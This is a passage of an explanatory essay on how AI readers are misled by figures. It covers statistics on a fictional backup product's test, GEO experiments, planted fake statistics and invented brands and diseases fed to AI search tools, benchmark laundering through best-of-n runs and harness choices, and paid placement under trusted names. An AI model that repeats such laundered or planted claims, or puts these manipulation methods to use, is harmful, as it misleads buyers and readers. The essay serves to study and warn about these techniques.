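| Denominator | A percentage of what? | The rival's 60 minutes. Dividing by Norvane's 35 minutes instead gives "71.4% faster" |
| Sample | How many cases, and who chose them? | Six machines, in the one test of four that the maker published |
| Comparison | Against which product, version and settings? | One rival, with version and settings unknown |
| Date | Has either product changed since? | Unknown |
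| Uncertainty | How different might a repeat of the test be? | Very different, as the next calculation shows |
| Who measured | Did they gain from the result? | The maker, which did |

### What six machines can establish

Suppose the maker restored each machine once with each product and recorded the time saved. Norvane saved 70, 45, 30, 10 and 10 minutes on five machines and took 15 minutes longer on the sixth. The mean saving is 25 minutes, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the savings spread around the mean, is 30 minutes.

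A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the average saving that Norvane would show over many such machines:

mean ± t × (standard deviation ÷ √number of machines) = 25 ± 2.57 × (30 ÷ √6) ≈ 25 ± 31 minutes

The multiplier t is 2.57 for six measurements and falls toward 1.96 as the number grows. The interval runs from about −6 to 56 minutes, or about −11% to 94% of the rival's 60 minutes, held fixed. The test is compatible with Norvane being somewhat slower than its rival and with Norvane almost eliminating the wait. It doesn't show that the two products are equally fast, because six machines are too few to tell.

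Nine machines with the same mean and spread would have given an interval of about 2 to 48 minutes, which barely excludes zero. Estimating the saving to within 5 percentage points would take about 380 machines, and justifying the decimal place would take about 3.8 million.

The calculation assumes that the savings roughly follow a bell curve and that the six machines resemble those customers use. It also leaves out the three tests that Norvane lost, so even this wide interval makes the product look better than it should.

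An AI reader could not do this calculation from Norvane's website, even if it found the sentence about six machines, because it would need the individual times or the standard deviation. If the standard deviation had been 3 minutes instead of 30, the interval would have been about 36% to 47%, but the marketing phrase would have been the same. The AI reader can still report that the figure comes from the maker's own test on six machines, and that the maker has not published how much the results varied.

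### The best case

If the rival took 90 minutes on the machine where Norvane saved 70, the claim "up to 78% less restore time" would be true, however poorly Norvane did on every other machine.

The best case also improves with the number of machines tested. If Norvane and its rival were equally fast on average, and the savings still had a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the best of six machines would show an average saving of about 38 minutes, and the best of 20 about 56. A maker that tests more machines can therefore advertise a bigger "up to" figure without having a better product. An AI reader can infer very little from that figure without the number of machines tested and the typical result.

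The most famous number in GEO is itself an "up to" figure. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that named the practice, reported that its methods could raise a page's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a critical survey of 45 studies, reports that people often repeat this figure as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT, which is much broader than what the experiment measured.

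### Whether AI readers favor figures

For each query, Aggarwal and colleagues gave the top five Google results to GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote an answer with citations. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages in nine ways and compared the answers. Their main score was the share of the answer's words attributed to the page, with extra weight for sentences near the start. The average was 19.3% for the original pages, 25.2% after the model added statistics and 27.2% after it added quotations. The relative gain was about 31% for statistics and 41% for quotations, which is the paper's headline figure.

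The results were less consistent on Perplexity, a commercial AI search product. Adding statistics raised the word-based score by only 9% but raised a score based on a language model's impressions by 37%. The gains also came partly from visibility that other pages lost. When Aggarwal and colleagues added statistics to all five pages, the page that Google ranked first lost 20.6% of its visibility, and the fifth-ranked page gained 97.9%.

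Martinez points out that the experiment did not strictly require the added statistics to be true. In one example, the rewriting model added a "staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to a page about robots and jobs, without citing a source or explaining what "involvement" meant. The page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

Marketers have since misreported the result. Radiant Elephant's *How Adding Statistics to Your Content Produces a 41% Visibility Gain* says that adding statistics raises the word-based score by 37% to 41%. The 41% gain came from adding quotations, and the 37% matches the impression score from the Perplexity test. An AI reader could catch the error by opening the original paper, but one that read only the marketing page would find an exact number and a reference to peer-reviewed research.

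A model can also quote a page without accepting its claims. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models two real web passages that disagreed on a yes-or-no question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and recorded which side the answer took. Adding information or scientific references to a passage made the models no more likely to side with it, and sometimes less likely. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question made them substantially more likely to side with it. The models saw no web address or date, so they had few clues about where a passage came from. Together with the GEO result, this suggests that a figure can get a page more space in an answer without changing the answer's conclusion. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

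Later work has mostly found smaller or less dependable effects from rewriting pages. Martinez describes a 2025 benchmark by Puerto and colleagues in which only three of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area gave a significant improvement, none of them in question answering. In a 2026 experiment with 252,000 trials, a page's relevance and its position among the results mattered most for the first citation, though explicit prices and recent dates also helped. In another benchmark, which included the search stage that Aggarwal and colleagues left out, rewriting the body text reduced final citations by about 6% because the rewritten pages were harder to find.

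Martinez nevertheless rates the support for "extractable" evidence, such as verifiable figures and definitions, as moderate to strong, probably because a model can easily lift a number from a page and attach a citation to it. Search Engine Land similarly argues that AI tools don't reward original data by default, but do reward research that clearly answers a measurable comparison. A page with an exact restore time closely matches a question about restore times, whether or not anyone measured that time.

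Tone may matter too. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote false passages in six styles, including news reports, blogs and technical language. Formal, objective prose misled models more on questions about a single fact, while narrative, subjective prose misled them more on questions that required combining facts. The study varied style, not the number of figures, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of Norvane's decimal.

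The marketing industry's own evidence has the same gaps as the figures it recommends. LeadCoverage's *Data-Led PR Programs Earn 3.5x More Artificial Intelligence Citations* (2026) describes a test in which the company, a marketing agency for logistics firms, issued one press release a week for a quarter. Releases that led with a specific number earned 3.5 times as many AI citations as the others. LeadCoverage's chief executive explains the result by saying, "AI cannot invent a number, so it cites whoever published one." At one release a week, the test covered about 13 releases, and the announcement does not give the size of either group. The measure also favored releases with numbers, because LeadCoverage counted how often AI tools cited its data, and a release about a new hire contains little data to cite.

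### Fifty thousand invented statistics

In March 2026, Metehan Yesilyurt used GPT-4.1 to invent tens of thousands of numbers and published them on a website called StateGlobe. *Publish stats, get cited* (Yesilyurt, 2026) describes the outcome seven months later. It appeared on the blog of Peec AI, which sells a tool for tracking brands in AI answers and which Yesilyurt joined in June. The French article *Publier de fausses statistiques pour être cité dans les LLM*, which translates much of the post, puts the cost at about $50 for more than 50,000 pages. The prompt contained little more than two sentences of instructions and a list of countries and topics.

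OpenAI's web crawler requested pages from the new site about 30,000 times in 12 hours. Google removed nearly all the pages from its index within a month, but ChatGPT kept citing them and had sent the site more than 10,000 visits by October. More than 330 other domains linked to the site, including Shopify, Bluehost and DHL, and its numbers appeared in an academic paper and in a bank's investment research. Each such reference makes an invented figure look better sourced to the next reader.

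Ten thousand visits to 50,000 pages is about one visit for every five pages in seven months. Yesilyurt also reports that StateGlobe ranked second to the data company Statista in Peec AI's own visibility tool, but on a few queries that Yesilyurt had chosen. The crawler's requests show only that OpenAI collected the pages, and a visit shows only that someone followed a link. Most importantly, there was no comparison site. Fifty thousand pages of accurate figures, or of prose with no figures, might have attracted just as many visits, because a page on an obscure topic in a small country may be the only one that matches the question. The account does establish that fabricated statistics can pass through an AI reader into serious publications without anyone asking who collected them.

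Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* reports an experiment on how often AI tools repeat invented details. Researchers at Fudan University published posts about a fictional "Cactus Gravity Protocol" that contained invented names and numbers. Counting from the day each tool first cited the posts, Grok linked to them in 30 of 32 answers and repeated an invented detail in 53%. ChatGPT repeated one in 10% of 20 answers and Google's AI in 6% of 33. Perplexity linked to the posts in 13 of 35 answers but repeated none of the details. The researchers didn't report names and numbers separately, so the experiment can't show whether figures spread more easily than other details.

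### A figure that the company never published

Mateusz Makosiewicz, who works for the search-marketing company Ahrefs, tested how AI products respond when an exact false figure competes with an official refusal to give one (*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, 2025). Makosiewicz invented a luxury paperweight brand called Xarumei and put 56 leading questions about it to eight AI products. Makosiewicz then added a list of official answers to the brand's website, including that the brand did not publish unit counts or revenue, and planted three false accounts elsewhere: a blog post, a Reddit discussion and a supposed investigation on Medium. These accounts contradicted one another and the official site, and they gave details that the site withheld, such as sales of 634 units in 2023 and a staff of nine.

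When Makosiewicz asked the same 56 questions again, Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted misinformation in about 37% to 39% of their answers. Gemini had earlier doubted that the brand existed. The two ChatGPT models repeated planted details in less than 7% of their answers and cited the official answers in 84%. Claude never used the site and kept saying the brand didn't exist.

Makosiewicz concludes that AI tools prefer specific fiction to vague truth. The test can't isolate that preference, because it involved one brand and had no version in which the planted accounts were equally vague. Besides supplying numbers, the Medium article first debunked some of the other false stories, which may have made its own claims more believable. Preferring an outside investigation to a company's statement about itself is also often sensible, since companies have reasons to deny things. Makosiewicz graded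 the answers, the questions were deliberately leading, and the models date from 2025. Ahrefs, like Peec AI, sells software for monitoring how AI tools describe a brand, and the post recommends it.

The official answer was still useful, because if Xarumei did not publish its sales, an outsider who reported exactly 634 units must have had a source, such as a leaked document or a former employee. An AI reader that looked for that source would have found none.

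## Benchmark laundering: how a vendor's own test comes to look independent

A figure can come from a real method and still mislead a reader who is wrong about who measured it. Suppose the backup industry shares a benchmark called RestoreMark, which is fictional, like Norvane. A *benchmark* is a test that anyone can run on competing products, with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule. Norvane's maker runs RestoreMark on its own product and publishes a score of 78 out of 100. A month later, a comparison site that has never run the benchmark lists Norvane at 78 and its rival at 74. An AI reader then tells a buyer that Norvane leads and links to the comparison site.

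*Benchmark laundering* makes a vendor's own test result look like an independent finding. First, the vendor gets a favorable score through choices that readers can't see from the number alone. Other pages then repeat the score without its conditions, until nothing connects it to the vendor. None of this requires a false statement, and the people who repeat the score may have no interest in the vendor.

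A vendor's own test looks more independent when it uses a shared benchmark instead of a private one, because the benchmark's name suggests neutrality. A reader can infer from the name only that the vendor didn't design the benchmark. The vendor still chose the settings, the number of attempts and the products to compare.

### Choices that raise a score

Besides hiding its worse results, as Norvane's maker did with its three lost tests, a vendor can raise the score itself by choosing favorable settings, which can matter as much as the product. In AI benchmarks, the settings include the *harness*, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers from one request to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a large effect on a benchmark made of unfamiliar puzzle games. The company changed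 how its model GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and handled long conversations, without changing the model itself. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, considered this fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided the company reports them clearly.

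The vendor also picks the comparison. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the test conditions. Astra ran at a reasoning setting called "xhigh" and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. These differences may have helped or hurt Astra, but a reader who sees only "5.5 points ahead" wouldn't know about them.

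Sometimes the comparison score comes from a different test. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) audited 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. Twenty-two took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight reran the competing models under one setup. Language models classified the reports, and no human has yet checked their work, although a script confirmed that every quotation was in the reports. If Norvane's 78 is new and its rival's 74 comes from the rival's own report two years ago, the gap may be due to different test procedures rather than a difference between the products.

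*Contamination* means that a developer trained the product on test items or close copies of them, so the score partly measures memory. A related effect appears in *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark that gives models some test cases and hides others. Thirteen of 14 models scored 10 to 22 points higher on the visible cases, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points higher. This gap isn't contamination in the strict sense, because the models were given those cases to work with, and two tasks widened it by design because their visible cases came from a different domain. The visible cases mostly inflated the scores and hardly changed the order of the models (the rank correlation was 0.96). Even without those two tasks, however, Argon ranked eighth on the hidden cases and fifth on the visible ones. To limit such effects, ARC Prize reports record scores only on puzzles that it keeps fully or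 partly private (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

### The best of ten attempts

A vendor can also raise its score by trying more than once. Suppose Norvane's engineers have ten equally good settings. Each has a true score of 70, which is its average over a very large number of runs, and single-run scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of 5. The engineers run each setting once and publish the highest result.

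If the noise follows a bell curve, a single run scores below 75 with probability 0.841. If the runs are independent, all ten score below 75 with probability 0.841¹⁰, or about 0.18. One attempt therefore reaches 75 only 16% of the time, but the best of ten does so 82% of the time. On average, the highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

expected best of ten = 70 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 77.7

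Norvane's 78 is therefore about what a product with a true score of 70 should produce. A slightly better rival, with a true score of 72 and only one attempt, would lose to that product about 84% of the time. Each additional attempt raises the expected best score by less. It is 72.8 for two attempts, 75.8 for five and about 80 for 27.

Real attempts usually resemble one another, which reduces the gain from picking the best one. If all ten runs share half of the noise variance, perhaps because they used the same machines, the expected best falls to 70 + 1.54 × 5 × √0.5 ≈ 75.4. Language models from one family also tend to fail on the same questions. In the scenarios Yang and Chen (2026) study in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, 27 similar versions need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

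Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a company tried or how similar they were. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden attempts it would take for a published lead to lose its statistical support. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, one third-place claim loses its support if the provider tried as few as three versions. In 391 of the 394 cases where one model ranked directly above another, the lead lacked statistical support even before any allowance for hidden attempts.

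Running the winning setting again removes the inflation. Its expected score is then 70, because the luck that made it the winner does not carry over. An AI reader can't rerun RestoreMark, but it can check whether the published score is the one the maker used to choose the setting.

### Private tryouts on a public leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, then the leading public ranking of chatbots. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into an Arena Score, adjusting for the strength of each opponent.

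Singh and colleagues analyzed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies tested several versions of a model privately and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and academic labs had none.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to measure the benefit. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. They also simulated the effect of many attempts, but the paper's figures conflict. The gain from 20 versions is about 50 points in the main text, while the gain from ten is about 100 in a summary box.

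LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the 100-point figure came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. It pointed out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. It denied favoritism, saying its policy had been public since March 2024 and any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for.

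The overlapping margins don't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the better of two identical copies benefits from this noise. The reply about new votes is stronger, because new votes work like a rerun. In the Norvane example, adding a second batch of data as large as the first would cut the expected inflation from 7.7 points to about 3.9. But those votes take time to arrive, and a news story on launch day quotes the score when it is most inflated. LMArena accepted part of this point. It promised that if a provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

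Both sides had a stake in the argument. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and LMArena was defending its own product.

LMArena also argues that private testing benefits everyone by helping companies find their best model. That is true when the versions really differ and the company releases the winner. But the programmer Simon Willison noted that the Llama 4 model that topped the Arena wasn't the one Meta released to the public. LMArena's updated policy restricts the leaderboard to generally available models (LMArena, 2025).

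A second dispute concerned training on Arena data, which companies collect as their models take part. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge, so the result is weak evidence about the live ranking. The experiment does show that a model can improve sharply on one test without becoming much better in general.

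### How the conditions fall away

After the vendor publishes a score, other people shorten it. The table follows Norvane's 78 across five pages, with invented wording.

| Page | What it tells a reader | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's test report | "In our own tests with tuned settings, Norvane scored 78 on RestoreMark 3. The rival's 74 is from its 2024 report." | The nine lower scores |
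| Press release | "Norvane scores 78 on RestoreMark, ahead of its rival's 74." | The tuned settings, the benchmark's version and the source of the rival's score |
| News item | "Norvane scored 78 on RestoreMark against its rival's 74, the company said." | A link to the test report, with its date and method |
| Comparison page | "RestoreMark: Norvane 78, rival 74" | "The company said" |
| AI answer | "Norvane outperforms its rival at restoring data", with a link to the comparison page | The name of the benchmark, and the fact that the comparison site tested nothing |

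Each cut is ordinary editing. A press release has little room for test settings, and a comparison table that lists scores but not testers leaves out "the company said" without anyone deciding to hide it. Readers of the comparison page then have no sign that the vendor ran the test.

The claim also broadens as its conditions disappear, from a score on one benchmark to a general statement about restoring data. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), which discusses coding tests, calls this mismatch the "meaning gap". A model's developers first generalize from a narrow score to a broad ability, and a wider audience then spreads the broad version. The paper accepts that a large and consistent lead is often reasonable shorthand for greater ability, but a four-point lead from ten attempts does not justify that shorthand.

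### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 scores can depend heavily on a condition that takes only a few words to state. The benchmark puts a model in a game without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score depended on the adapted setup, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's lower figure in the November newsletter *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

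ARC Prize explained the two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, when it tested the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with features its developer built for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

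All four scores are correct, and none were laundered, since ARC Prize built the benchmark, ran the tests and published both results for each model. But a page that repeats only "100%" leaves out the test setup and the difference of about 30 points between setups.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that in September many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol without noting that the scores came from different setups. The 99.9% came from the adapter and the 7.8% from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which makes the improvement eightfold instead of thirteenfold. Some reporters did keep the condition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives both scores and argues that the higher one needs its caveat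 every time someone quotes it.

Careful sourcing would not necessarily have prevented the error. A summary table on ARC Prize's own site lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, with no column for the harness. ARC Prize explains in the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that results may use either harness. An AI reader that opened only the summary table would correctly cite the organization that ran the test and still make the same unequal comparison.

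The source can also change. The Next Web reports that Fortune magazine compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 launch post and found that five scores had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it made things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Some edits favored Anthropic's models. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry a few points of noise, and an outside specialist said that scores routinely move in the last hours before a launch. An AI reader that fetched the post while it showed 2% would have reported that figure, so a score's provenance includes when the page was read.

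### What the public record preserves

Few records would let an AI reader recover these conditions, at least for AI models, the products whose scores researchers have audited most closely. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and looked for the basic settings needed to rerun each test, such as the limit on answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

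The gap was widest in companies' reports on their own models. The collection held results from both the developer and an outside party for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, the outside parties' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' entries included 0.0%. Much of the collection was converted automatically or scraped from leaderboards, so some of these settings may exist in documents the process missed. An AI reader that relied on the same leaderboards would not see them either.

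Comparing sources is rarely possible, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold doesn't account for random variation, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Even so, a single score should have wider error bars than its publisher usually gives it. In Türkoğlu's sample, only eight of the 40 technical reports included any third-party evaluation, and none of the 26 published since 2024 mentioned more than one training run.

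No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI readers distinguish vendor-run results from independent ones. Researchers could easily test this by showing an agent three versions of the same comparison page, one that names the vendor as the tester, one that names an independent laboratory and one that names nobody. They could measure how strongly the agent endorses the product in each case and whether its answer mentions the tester.

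Scores given without the tester's name matter most, because laundered scores appear in that form. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) finds that developers report most scores for the most advanced AI models themselves, and that independent checks follow weeks to months later. When a page gives a new model's score without naming the tester, an AI reader should therefore assume, unless it finds evidence otherwise, that the developer ran the test.

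## Authority laundering: promotional claims published under trusted names

Norvane's maker could also publish its result under somebody else's name. For a fee, a distribution service will place its press release on a local newspaper's website, where "Norvane took 35 minutes and its rival took 60" appears below the newspaper's logo. Nobody at the newspaper ran the test or asked how many other tests there were. An AI reader that identifies the source by the web address may then tell a buyer that the newspaper found Norvane faster.

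*Authority laundering* means publishing a promotional claim under a trusted name, so that readers credit it to an organization that never checked it. The claim may be true, and the organization may have agreed to host it. The usual methods differ in who wrote the text and in what signs of its authorship an AI reader receives.

| Route | Who wrote the text | Who seems to stand behind it | Sign that may survive in the text |
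|---|---|---|---|
| Press release on a news site | The company or its PR agency | The newspaper or news agency | A distributor's name where a reporter's would be |
| Sponsored or contributor article | The advertiser, or a freelancer it paid | The publication's editors | A "sponsored" or "contributor" label |
| Page on a trusted domain | Whoever obtained the space | The domain's owner | Part of the address, such as a subdomain |
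| Experts or institutes presented as neutral | The company's employees | Independent scientists | Acknowledgments and funding statements |
| Preprint or weak journal | Anyone who submits a paper | The scientific community | The name of the server or journal, and oddities in the paper |
| AI answer | The seller, in the model's paraphrase | An impartial assistant | A link to the page, if the reader follows it |

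### Borrowed space on news sites

Distributors openly sell association with news organizations. In June 2026, PRNEWS.IO, a marketplace for sponsored content, announced that it would supply its clients' press releases to the website of the Associated Press (AP), a news cooperative that serves thousands of outlets. Its announcement, *PRNEWS.IO becomes an official Associated Press (AP) partner* (2026), stresses AP's reputation for reliability. EIN Presswire (2022), another distributor, had made a similar announcement four years earlier.

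The PRNEWS.IO announcement reached readers the same way. It ran on a subdomain of the Picayune Item, a local newspaper, and an identical copy ran on a Chester County news site. In both, the byline is "PRUnderground", a press release service. The two addresses begin with "smb" and "pr", which indicate where the text came from, but only to an AI reader that knows what they mean.

Placing promotional copy on trusted sites may work less often than distributors suggest. According to *What is AI actually reading* (McCormick, 2026), a May 2026 report by Muck Rack, a PR database, found that journalism made up 27% of citations in AI answers and that the share for press releases had fallen from 6% in December 2025 to near its July 2025 level of 1.2%. Bospar, a PR agency, puts the new press release share at 1.1% and the share for paid and advertorial content at 0.3%. Search Engine Journal reports that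 AI tools rarely cite the copies distributors place on sites such as Yahoo Finance and MSN.

These counts probably miss some of the laundering. BuzzStream's *The Role of News Publications in AI Citations* acknowledges that some sites repost press releases without labeling them, and a count by domain would record those pages as journalism. Citation counts also leave out anything the model used without citing.

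Promotion is harder to recognize in contributor articles. In 2019, Forbes removed a flattering article about the financier Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender. *Forbes removes article about Jeffrey Epstein* (Roush, 2019) quotes the New York Times' finding that a public relations firm had supplied the text to a contributing writer, who said he received $600 for adding his byline and posting it. According to PR Daily's *Epstein puff pieces put focus on PR and pay-to-play publishing*, HuffPost and National Review also ran promotional pieces about Epstein. A careful AI reader could have noticed that the Forbes author was a contributor, but not that somebody had paid him. The Decoder's *One in four quotes in AI chatbot responses comes from journalism* describes a Muck Rack analysis in which AI answers cited Forbes more often than any other publication except Reuters.

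Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, tried to measure how exposed AI search is to such placements. They define a *content-injection barrier* as how hard it is in practice to publish under a given kind of name. They rate the barrier low for social platforms and self-owned sites, medium for news media and companies, and high for universities and governments. They put questions about American and Japanese political parties to three AI search products and classified the citations in 3,861 answers. On the American questions, low-barrier sources made up 12.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's citations and at most 0.1% of GPT-5's. Claude Sonnet 4 drew 59.3% of its citations from medium-barrier sources.

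The classification relied on each page's address and its domain's registration record. A press release on a newspaper's site would therefore probably be classified as news media, even though the seller only had to pay a fee to publish it there. Mochizuki and Noguchi also point to a cruder trick. In the Doppelganger influence operation, more than 700 fake news websites copied the designs of real ones. The real organizations had no part in those pages, and comparing addresses would have exposed the fakes.

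### Experts, journals and the answer itself

In 2000, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review concluding that the weed killer Roundup poses no health risk to humans. Its three listed authors worked at New York Medical College, the University of Utrecht and a Canadian health sciences company. In 2017, a lawsuit made public internal emails from Monsanto, which developed Roundup. In one, an employee proposed saving money on a new paper by having Monsanto write it while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", and recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review that way. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the journal withdrew the review in late 2025, after other papers had cited it 614 times. The retraction notice also criticized the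 review for basing its conclusion about cancer on Monsanto's unpublished studies when other studies existed.

The paper's acknowledgments thank Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" to parts of the work, and Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, maintains that this was appropriate disclosure. An AI reader that reached the acknowledgments would have learned that Monsanto was involved, but not that its employees had helped write the paper.

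The retraction is disputed. Undark (2026) reports that the pharmacologist Christopher Borgert organized more than 60 researchers to oppose it, and *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, by Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, calls for its reversal. Bayer also points to regulators that reached similar conclusions through their own assessments. The ghostwriting does not show that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, causes cancer, but it does mean that nobody should count the review as an independent finding that it doesn't. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) describes an inquiry into two other papers, so more cases may follow.

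*The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (Undark, 2025), by Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes, who asked the journal to retract the review, traces how it spread to other trusted sources. Health agencies in the United States and New Zealand cited it without caveats even after the emails came out. Wikipedia editors kept it because it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and had not been retracted, and many AI models are trained on Wikipedia. A farmer or an AI reader could therefore encounter Monsanto's text under the name of a government agency or an encyclopedia. Each new citation made the claim look better supported without adding a new test of glyphosate.

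Readers also had reason to treat the journal's name with some caution. Kaurov and Oreskes cite an analysis of the tobacco and nicotine papers the journal published between January 2013 and June 2015. Authors with tobacco industry ties had written 96% of them, and none reached a negative conclusion. The journal has since changed editors and stopped considering papers supported by tobacco companies.

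Getting a claim into a weaker venue takes much less effort. In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether language models would repeat it. Her team posted two blog entries and two papers on a preprint server, a site for research that hasn't been peer reviewed. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the clues they left. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the funding came from the "Galactic Triad", and at least one paper stated outright that it was made up. Microsoft's Copilot still called bixonimania "intriguing and relatively rare", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. These were early 2024 models, and they may have had access to only fragments of the papers. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake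 Disease*, three researchers also cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted their paper.

A promotional claim can also gain authority from the AI assistant that repeats it. The Reuters Institute finds that people in places such as Hong Kong, Turkey and Hungary often use AI to evaluate news sources, so the assistant also affects which other names they trust. AI assistants are not yet reliable enough for that role. Pew Research Center summarizes a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in which 81% of 3,000 AI answers about news had some kind of problem. The links in an answer may not lead to the original article either. In tests reported by Columbia Journalism Review, AI search tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles.

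A similar phrase, "AI authority laundering", refers to a different attack. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues make tiny changes to an image so that a model confidently describes something that is not in it. Like a promoter, the attacker exploits people's trust in the model, but does so by altering the image and needs no trusted publisher.

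### Which sources models prefer

Promoters have a reason to pay for a trusted name only if models respond to it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated that response. They took fictional people, buildings and events and prepared pairs of data tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Thirteen open-weight models had to say which version was right, first with no sources and then with each table attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media account. The measure is how far the attribution moves the model's answer:

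source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, with no sources named)

When claims have equally plausible details, any preference between them must come from the source. All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one without. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts.

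The ranking reversed when Schuster and colleagues repeated the weaker source's table. Given one government table and two identical tables from social media, every model favored the social media version, even when both copies came from the same account and the second added no evidence. The average shift was 30 percentage points with one account and 34 with two. When a single table named two accounts in its heading, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favored the government table. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources. The PRNEWS.IO announcement could reach an AI reader as the same text on two sites.

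Instructing the models to judge credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer the same way with and without repetition. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference. The models in this study chose between two short tables without reasoning first, so a search agent that can investigate a conflict may behave differently.

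### Research agents and a single false document

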